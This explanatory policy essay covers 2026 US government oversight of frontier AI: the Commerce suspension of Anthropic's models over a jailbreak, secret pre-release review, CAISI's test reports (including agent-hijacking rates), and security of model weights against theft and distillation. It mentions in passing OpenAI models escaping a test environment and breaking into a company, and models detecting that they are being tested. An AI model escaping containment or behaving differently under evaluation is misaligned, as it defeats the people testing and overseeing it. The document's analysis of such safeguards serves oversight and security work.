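On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, ordering it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, wherever they were. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick also threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Bloomberg, which saw a copy of the letter (News Times, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both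 models off for everybody. Its business customers had the same difficulty. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client advisory, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, warned that an internal tool might pass a foreign employee's request to the model without the employee logging in to it.

Lutnick did give a general reason. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, says officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. But Bloomberg found no explanation in the letter of why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic also complained about the lack of explanation in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, and wrote that officials had described a possible jailbreak to it only verbally.

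Anthropic made two main objections in its statement. It said the flaws Fable 5 had found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also said perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible for any developer. American officials, AISI and private testers had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that a rule of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

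Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which appeared at the end of the month, supports the first objection with a test. Every model the company tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not stop anyone from getting this ability. By then, more than 100 security specialists and company leaders had asked the government to lift the order, arguing that it could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026).

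Anthropic's test showed that the jailbreak had so far exposed no abilities unique to the newest model. It could not rule out that a skilled attacker could have extended the jailbreak to reach such abilities. Officials may have had this in mind, but Lutnick's letter did not make the argument.

The legal basis was also shaky. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on one provision that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and another that lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence for particular exports when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries. He applied the second provision to all foreigners, although it concerns specific countries. The bureau had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled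 technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the code, was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought it had none.

On 18 June 2026, members of the U.S. House of Representatives asked the Commerce Department whether it had held the consultation and given the public notice that the statute requires. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology firm with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive set aside. Within days Commerce had lifted the controls, leaving no order for a judge to block.

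### How the suspension ended

Lutnick lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex to his letter, and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. He wrote that the company's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time". On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and the public could use Fable 5 again the next day.

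Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to a copy of the final letter that Reuters saw (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company did not meet these commitments.

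Anthropic's own post describes a larger package. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work beside the government's testers, computing power for their research, and quick notice of significant jailbreaks. Some of this continued work the company had been doing for nearly two years, so it is hard to say how much the directive added.

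It also trained a new filter, which blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but interrupts more harmless programming work than before. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If this is accurate, the Commerce Department's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards in place when their secretary ordered the models restricted.

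### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI faced a milder form of control before its next launch. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported, citing one source, that the National Cyber Director's office and the White House office that advises the president on science and technology had asked the company to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government approved. OpenAI largely confirmed this the next day in a blog post quoted by Fortune (2026). It said it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request and had told the government who they were, but did not want such a process to become the "long-term default".

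That wording leaves unclear who picked the partners. Cybersecurity News (2026) quotes an internal memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The memo is consistent with his post on X, reported by teiss, in which he accepted extensive testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the group at around 20 organisations, which OpenAI did not name. The wider release followed in July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, so the public waited only weeks.

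Anthropic had already used staged release in April, when it gave an early version of Mythos to a limited group because it thought the model too dangerous to distribute widely. In June, however, the government made the final decision on who got early access. That may make sense for defending power grids, since officials know more than an AI company about which operators matter most. But outsiders cannot check how officials choose. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit to obtain government records, alleges that neither the partners for Mythos 5 nor the criteria for choosing them are public. It also argues that independent and open-source developers seem to have no way to get onto such lists, although hospitals and banks run a great deal of open-source code.

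### The August framework and the British testers

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework the order called for. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The administration decided not to publish the framework, so reports of its contents rely on people who learned of them through White House meetings.

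Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) cites those people as saying that a covered model must be closed, meaning that the company keeps the weights to itself. The model must also have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, neither of which the framework clearly defines. This sounds looser than the order, under which a model's hacking ability determines whether it is covered. During the 30 days, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review.

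The government also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testers then see something close to what the public will get, but if they find a serious fault, the company has little time to fix it and has probably already planned the launch.

The exclusion of open models, whose weights anyone can download, is harder to defend on security grounds, because a company can't reverse their release. As reported, the framework provides for a review only of releases that a company can reverse, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in an evening. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was never the right tool for Chinese open models. A Chinese developer indeed has no reason to volunteer, but the exclusion also covers open models from other countries.

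The US government's wish to test first also affected Britain. On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An unnamed American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". Anthropic had listed AISI among Fable 5's testers before its June launch, which is consistent with the official's claim only if American agencies had tested that model before AISI did.

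Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. It announced that only a set of US organisations had the model and that it was coordinating with the government to widen access. Politico inferred that Anthropic withheld the model because of the request, but the company declined to comment.

It is reasonable for the American government to want to go first when a model can find flaws in its systems, because each extra organisation that holds the model gives attackers another place to steal it from. But if AISI must wait up to 30 days for its turn, the company has to either delay the launch or give AISI less time, which loses some of the benefit of a second team of testers. AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025 took more than three months.

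The administration now seems to agree, or at least to have given way. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that American developers could again give AISI early access without falling out with the White House. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026), the Reuters version of the story, says that neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies had immediately responded to requests for comment. The reversal is therefore less well established than the request, which a British official had confirmed.

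Conner (2026) reviewed the framework in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October, while it was still unpublished, and listed its effect on sharing with foreign governments among the things outsiders could not tell. Anthropic went on to put Fable 5.2 on general sale on 9 November and invited organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

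### Is the review voluntary?

President Trump's order does not legally require a licence, a point repeated in the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In a social media post quoted by Fortune (2026), the administration wrote that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models". A writer at Just Security, a legal journal, argues that Trump could not lawfully have required licences without pointing to a statute or getting Congress to pass one.

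Many critics from different sides of American politics think the framework is mandatory in practice, whatever the law says. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, calls it voluntary "in name only". Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that it was a "de facto licensing regime". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cites the Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 episodes as proof that the testing programme had been involuntary from the start.

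The Fable 5 episode is imperfect proof, because Anthropic had let the government test the safeguards before launch and still lost the model. But it did show that Commerce could impose a licence requirement overnight, whatever section 3(c) might suggest. The treatment of GPT-5.6 is better evidence for the critics. No published order required OpenAI to limit its customers, but it agreed to do so two weeks after a rival had lost its best products. According to Cybersecurity News, Lutnick had advised the company not to launch without approval from several agencies. Such advice carries weight, even without an explicit threat, when it comes from someone who has just shut down a competitor's models.

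However, a large developer could evidently stay out of the reviews for at least a while. Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, reports that the White House was still urging Meta to join in late June. Many firms with less advanced systems also seem likely to fall outside the framework. The pressure to take part is greatest on the few companies that sell closed models at the frontier, and for them participation is much less voluntary in practice than in law.

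The label also makes official decisions harder to challenge. A company that accepts an informal request has no formal order to contest, and under section 5 it can't use the executive order to enforce any right in court. The James Madison Institute, a conservative think tank in Florida, fears that an administration able to block a developer's revenue could extract concessions unrelated to safety, including on what models may say. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick explained lifting the controls by saying the government had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, a phrase vague enough to cover a software fix or a political demand. Wingrove and Metz describe the directive as the latest clash in a long feud between Anthropic and the administration, though they report no evidence that the feud caused the directive.

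### Discretion or a power set in statute

The best argument for leaving officials free to act is speed. Anyone who finds a serious jailbreak can post it online, and attackers can use it the same night. Writing a regulation takes months, and a court may need days to hear both sides. The models were offline within hours of Lutnick's letter. Officials may also have intelligence they can't explain without showing attackers where the weakness is. They can also adjust conditions as they learn more, while a technical threshold written into a statute might be out of date before Congress could amend it.

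Another article in Just Security suggests that, without broader safety rules for AI, one-off private directives may be all that Commerce has. That is a reason to excuse the officials for using one, but a weaker reason to favor such directives. The Fable 5 episode showed that officials can act quickly when they have discretion, but also that a mistake could do a lot of harm, since the order took a useful tool from every customer, including people who defend networks. A commentator in Lawfare would have preferred a formal assessment of risks and benefits to a system that relied on "Amazon's CEO making phone calls".

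Five Democratic U.S. senators argued for a statute in a letter to the administration on 3 August 2026. They accepted that the government must be able to act, citing the escape of OpenAI's models from a test environment in July. But they argued that customers and allies who can't predict whether an American model will stay available will turn to Chinese ones. Their evidence for this is thin. They note that a Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the suspension, but that reflects what investors expected rather than what customers did. They also note that the company OpenAI's models had broken into used a Chinese model for its investigation because American ones refused to help. That was a drawback of the safeguards, and the filter Anthropic added to get Fable 5 back would tend to make it worse.

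The senators' questions to the administration are more useful, because together they outline a fair procedure. A company would receive notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, protection for its trade secrets, a decision by a set deadline and some form of appeal. Officials would have separate standards for emergencies. They would also have to distinguish between an isolated jailbreak, a flaw the company can repair and an ability that makes the model too dangerous to offer.

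Some of this is possible under existing law. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could publish an export control based on technical features, so that every developer would know what worries the government. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* describes the order's benchmark as a basis for a compulsory system, since a regulator would need a way to measure when a model had become dangerous. Anthropic is drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score each jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how hard it is to discover. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on the first measure. A regulator could use such a scale, but would want someone other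 than the developer to do the scoring.

Support for a legal power to block releases is broader than the dispute over Fable 5 might suggest. Anthropic endorsed such a power in the statement protesting against the directive, provided that the process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthony Aguirre, who heads the AI-risk campaign group the Future of Life Institute, called the order a step in the right direction but wanted a legal power to block releases, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Representative Lori Trahan co-sponsors the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which Fortune (2026) describes as putting oversight of frontier models under a civilian-led federal framework. That would depart clearly from the order, which gives the central decision to the NSA.

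Anthropic later drafted its own bill and circulated it in Congress, and Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Model evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws, but Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Safety advocates called Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

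The critics have a point about the test, because the government would struggle to prove before a release that a catastrophe was imminent. The harm usually depends on what some unknown person will later do with the model, and the government's evidence might be a few weeks of testing, perhaps with signs that the model had detected that it was being tested. By the time the danger was clearly imminent, the model might already be in use. A standard based on the likelihood and severity of harm could let the government block a dangerous model earlier, but it would also give officials more room to block a safe one. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a test that makes its own products hard to stop, though it also has recent experience of how badly a less strictly limited power can work.

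The requirement to go to court is easier to defend, and it need not slow the government down. Congress could let an agency suspend a model for a few days in an emergency, then require it to persuade a judge that the suspension was justified, in a closed hearing if the evidence was secret. Under such a law, Lutnick could still have acted on the evening of 12 June, but within the week his department would have had to show what Amazon's jailbreak gave an attacker that Claude Haiku 4.5 did not.

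## Secrecy about government tests and rules

Officials who test a frontier model can withhold the dangerous details they find, the model's scores, and the rules of the review, and secrecy protects something different in each case.

Dangerous details include working jailbreaks, code that exploits an unrepaired software flaw, and correct answers about warhead design. An attacker could use any of them immediately. The AI company's engineers and the owners of the flawed software need to see them, but a hospital choosing a chatbot does not.

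Test scores are less useful to attackers than details of the tests. A high score might still show a foreign spy agency which company's weights are worth stealing, or a criminal which model to try. But customers need scores to compare products, researchers need them to check companies' claims, and rival developers could learn from them where their own safeguards are weak. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they select.

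The rules determine which models officials review and who gets early access. Keeping the exact threshold secret is useful because a developer who knew it could train a model to score just below it and escape review. The other rules seem less useful to an attacker. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), companies outside the process, policymakers, researchers and American allies are among those who have to guess what the rules are.

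### What CAISI used to publish

Before June 2026, CAISI published detailed reports on some of the models it tested. A September 2025 report covered DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download. CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that the American models outperformed DeepSeek's on nearly all of the 19 benchmarks CAISI used.

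NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model matched DeepSeek's best at a 35% lower cost on average. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.

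A business planning to let a DeepSeek agent read incoming email could act on that last figure, which showed that a stranger's message was much more likely to hijack a DeepSeek agent than an American agent.

Publication also let people dispute the results. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) mentions that DeepSeek has contested CAISI's choice of benchmarks. Some suspicion is reasonable when an American agency evaluates a Chinese competitor. But in its next report on the company, in May 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier and also found it cheaper, a finding that an agency determined to flatter American firms might have left out.

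### The June instruction and what followed

On 9 June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented Executive Order 14409. CAISI would still test models and share the results inside the government. The instruction came amid growing concern that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story.

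The White House gave no detailed explanation. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* only that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, so rivalry between agencies may also have been a factor.

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Budd (2026) agreed that the NSA's expertise was critical and asked that the agency work alongside CAISI. He wanted CAISI's research published "to the extent possible" because open findings help other researchers and the companies and organisations that build tests, and because CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had shown American businesses which Chinese models to avoid.

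Budd had praised CAISI's work on Chinese models, and CAISI soon resumed it, although there is no public evidence that his letter was the cause. CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, on 8 July. NIST (2026) published the 21-page assessment, in which CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release but behind the leading American models.

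On 23 July, CAISI and its British counterpart published a joint report on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), testers gave the model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser and asked it to build attacks. Kimi K3 never built the most serious kind, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack in one attempt in ten. A report on Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, followed on 17 September.

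NIST's list of CAISI's work includes no evaluation of an American model since the instruction. The Kimi K3 report gives only averages for unnamed American models, whereas the earlier DeepSeek report compared named ones. The list does include an older test that CAISI's predecessor ran with the British institute before a model's release, and whose results it published.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, states that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". That is too broad, given the three assessments of Chinese models, but it fits what has happened with American models. By then the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (SI), after President Trump's preferred term for AI. On 24 November CAISI published draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best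 Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027. CAISI has therefore resumed publishing its methods, and its results for Chinese models, but not its results for American ones.

This selection is odd if officials fear that publishing scores helps attackers. Four days before the deadline Moonshot had set for releasing Kimi K3's weights, CAISI announced that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Once the weights were out, a criminal could run the model with no company watching. Someone who learned of the same weakness in a closed American model would still need an account, which the company could ban.

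A better reason to treat the two groups differently is that CAISI gets early access to American models only if the companies consent, and a company may share less if it expects its weaknesses to be made public. CAISI needs no permission to test a model that anyone can download. But this reason is weak for American models already on sale, because CAISI could test them as any customer could.

### The framework and the lawsuit

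The White House went further and published none of its framework for reviewing models before release. On 4 August officials briefed a group of invited companies on the framework. Semafor reported that they also told the companies of plans for a public event to promote it later that month. The review is voluntary, and some in the industry worried that firms left out of the briefing would not take part because they knew so little about it.

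In September, more than two dozen organisations on the left and right asked for the text of the White House AI framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Democrats in Congress were still pressing for it a month later (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records and lets agencies withhold them only on listed grounds. It also asked which companies were taking part and what law the framework was based on. It sued on 1 September and asked a federal judge in Washington to order a quick answer. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argued that the records would lose their value if they came late, because models were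 already going through the review and California's legislature was about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal rules.

The government's first response was 132 pages long. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, got the pages from Protect Democracy and found almost nothing in them (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government. The administration still declined to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

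In a letter on 30 October, Cairncross's office refused to release the records and enclosed an index of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes 30 records totaling 60 pages. The government said it could not release any part of them.

| Records withheld | Pages | Grounds the government gave |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; the 2015 information-sharing law; confidential advice within government |
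| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Confidential advice within government |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a model early, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; the 2015 information-sharing law; confidential business information |

The national security ground covers only properly classified records. But in August an unnamed White House official, defending the decision not to publish, told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy took this to mean that the framework was unclassified. It also pointed out that the executive order provides for a classified benchmarking process but does not call for the rest of the framework to be secret. Officials can classify a document after writing it, so the framework may have been unclassified in August and classified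 later, but a judge might well ask when and why they classified it.

The index also gives some idea of how the government chose trusted partners. The government withheld their names partly because they came from confidential customer lists that had reached Cairncross's office. It therefore seems that the companies proposed customers and officials cleared them, which fits Sam Altman's description of approval "customer by customer". The only record the government identified on the framework's legal basis was the May draft, which predates the signed order by nine days.

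Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds by 6 November, and the framework remains unpublished.

### Does the secrecy buy anything?

Anthropic's experience with Mythos shows that defenders can make good use of extra time. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that members of Project Glasswing, who had an early version of Mythos starting in April, found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. They had a head start of about four months before Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, which, like Mythos, builds complete attacks by itself. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

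But they got it because Anthropic held back the model. The company publicly described what Mythos could do on the day it announced the programme. OpenAI has likewise publicly rated one of its models Critical for hacking. Attackers would rarely learn much from a government score beyond what the developer had already made public, except in the weeks before an announcement.

Keeping test questions secret is easier to justify. Developers train models on text from the internet, and if the questions and answers are there, a model can memorize them. Its score then rises without any gain in ability, and testers have to write a new test. This reason for secrecy doesn't apply to scores, which can be published without revealing the questions.

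Hiding scores mainly harms people with the least access. CAISI has an agreement to support the testing of AI models that federal agencies buy. A rural hospital has no such arrangement and must rely on what the seller tells it. Secrecy also keeps researchers from checking the government's work. The Kimi K3 report explained its method, so readers could see that the model's overall hacking score came from a single benchmark and was less certain than the others. Outside researchers cannot examine an unpublished assessment of an American model in that way, even if it leads officials to ask for a delay.

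Secret rules also risk favouritism. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that this administration has used regulation to set companies against one another and has retaliated against AI firms that restricted how it could use their technology. Protect Democracy has not shown that officials picked any trusted partner as a favour. But without published criteria, a company cannot tell whether an unfavourable decision reflects a security judgement or a grudge, and an official who decided fairly cannot prove it.

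### Publishing part of the information

Officials could avoid much of this conflict by publishing later or publishing less. Delay makes sense for dangerous details, and the companies' 2025 accounts of government testing described serious flaws after engineers had repaired them. There is no obvious reason CAISI could not do the same under its own name. It could publish a report on an American model on the day of the model's general release, when spies and customers will be able to try the model anyway.

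Summaries are a suitable way to publish test scores. The Kimi K3 report gave results from both public and private tests without printing the private questions. CAISI could do the same for a named American model and include the margin of error. NIST is already building a similar service for ordinary abilities, which grades models in selected areas on data that NIST keeps to itself (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Outside firms can also contribute tests. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark for chemistry risks developed with CAISI (FedScoop, 2026, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*).

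Readers of a summary have to trust whoever wrote it. Officials could partly address this problem by showing the full results to independent evaluators with security clearances, or to congressional committees in closed session.

The government could compromise by publishing the framework with the sensitive lines blacked out. It seems unlikely that all seven pages are sensitive, because the signed order already gives the length of the review and names the official who decides which models it covers. The government could keep the threshold secret and still publish the criteria for choosing partners, the deadlines and any way for a company to object.

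Whether to withhold the partners' names is harder to decide. While only a few organisations have a powerful model, a list of them could help thieves find it. That danger largely passes once the model is on general sale. The earliest of the withheld messages date from late June, when only partners had GPT-5.6, but that model has long been generally available. The remaining reason for secrecy is the companies' interest in keeping their customer lists private, and the government could ask those customers whether they mind being named.

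## Protecting model weights from theft

Most of a company's safeguards work only while the company runs the model. Its filters and account monitoring are separate programs on its own computers, so a thief who copied the weights could run the model without them. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but the thief could retrain the model to stop refusing. The thief could also ignore government reviews and lists of trusted partners.

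Stealing a model is also far cheaper than building one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. A thief would also need to know the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), but might work that out from the weights.

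### Why a model in use is hard to lock away

A company could keep weights fairly safe on a disk in a vault, but then it could not sell access to the model. Chips have to load the weights to answer a question, and millions of customers expect answers over the internet at any hour. Engineers also need the weights to study and improve the model. In her CSET post, Beers warns that it could take years just to develop the option of protecting some models from foreign states, because strangers constantly use those models.

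The size of the weights helps the defender. A frontier model takes up terabytes, while an answer to a customer is a few kilobytes of text, so a company can limit how much data leaves the computers that hold the weights. Some experts RAND interviewed thought such limits were extremely useful, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and would badly disrupt normal use.

Both views are reasonable, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a service sends out a million words a second, at six bytes a word. A thief who used all of that capacity could remove a terabyte in about 46 hours. If the company divided the service equally among 100 sites, each with its own limit on outgoing data, a thief inside one site would need more than six months, but the company would have to guard 100 copies of the weights.

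### Copying a model through its outputs

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In "distillation", the rival asks the model many questions and trains another model on the answers. The new model has its own weights and imitates the original, perhaps imperfectly. The rival has to pay for this training, whereas someone who steals the weights gets the finished model.

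Better security at the data centre does not prevent distillation, because the copier uses the service as a customer would. RAND's suggested defences include limiting the number of questions per account and blocking suspicious questions. A copier can get around the limit by opening many accounts. RAND's experts agreed that they were very uncertain how well such attacks work.

### RAND's five security levels

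RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights and asked experts how feasible each was for different attackers. It then defined five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker that a company at that level could probably stop. Each level includes the defences of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added defences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyists, and hackers who attack targets at random | Multi-factor login, commercial security software |
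| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying hard, a programme against insider threats, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
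| 5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | Weights on a network with no outside connection, supervision of everyone who enters, eight independent layers |

A company has to defend every route to the weights, because a thief needs only one. Excellent software security is little use if a visitor can take control of a computer by plugging in a doctored USB cable, which RAND found on sale for $180. At security level 4 and above, RAND assumes attackers know of many software flaws nobody else has found, so the most important protections have to be in hardware. One of these is "confidential computing", in which the chip keeps the weights in a sealed area that even the machine's operator cannot read.

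RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach level 5, and that companies would probably need help from the national security agencies to do so. Its experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but not about levels 4 and 5. Some thought level 3 defences would stop any attacker, while others thought no defence would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A company's claim to have reached level 4 or 5 would therefore be much harder to assess than a claim about level 2.

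The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI companies and government specialists, is trying to produce a buildable design for level 5. The preliminary draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It would put the weights in small "enclaves" inside a network with no outside connection. Physical limits would keep large amounts of data from leaving an enclave by cable, so staff would have to carry large transfers on encrypted drives.

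This design covers only training and internal use, so it avoids the hardest part of the problem, which is protecting a model that serves the public. It would suit a company that kept its best model to itself to automate AI research, which is the main case the task force has in mind. A company that also sold the model would still need another way to protect the copies serving customers.

### Where the companies stand

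Companies are hard to place on RAND's scale. In a later RAND report, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft used a mix of security standards, including RAND's levels. Anthropic and Google had strengthened their security as their models became more dangerous. But in May 2025 Anthropic narrowed a standard that concerned insiders, who are a central threat at level 3.

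Level 5 still seems some way off, as the task force aims to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. Security leaders from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the task force's work. In *After Mythos*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Covino write that most frontier companies are vulnerable to highly capable states and criminals. If they are right about the criminals, most companies fall short even of level 3, but they cite no tests of company systems.

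### An intrusion and an arrest

One such test became public in October 2026. Cathedral, a security startup founded by former members of the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency, used AI agents to test Anthropic's systems under its bug bounty programme. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents found paths into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems.

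The agents got in through third-party business software. According to Ifeng (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news site summarising the *Washington Post*'s reporting, the agents reached meeting records, salaries, job offer details and internal chats about advanced models. Anthropic said the affected systems also held some business contacts and basic user account records, but that Cathedral did not reach the weights, the code of its AI systems, or customers' conversations with Claude.

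Anthropic added that Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, so the 12 hours may cover only the successful part of the attempt. In a statement quoted by Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), Anthropic said it had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and cut off access the same day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security and breaking the programme's rules. Cathedral, which sells security tools to companies and the government, replied that it had minimised its access to data.

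Anthropic confirmed the access, so the episode is good evidence of a weakness in its business systems. Alex Stamos, a security executive at another AI company who reviewed Cathedral's report, thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software better. RAND's level 3 calls for suppliers to be as secure as the company itself, and these evidently weren't. Nobody showed a route from those systems to the weights, although a hostile state would have had no reason to stop and report what it found.

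On 9 October the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer, whom they accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The engineer pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by Ifeng, so the case is not yet evidence that an insider spied on the company.

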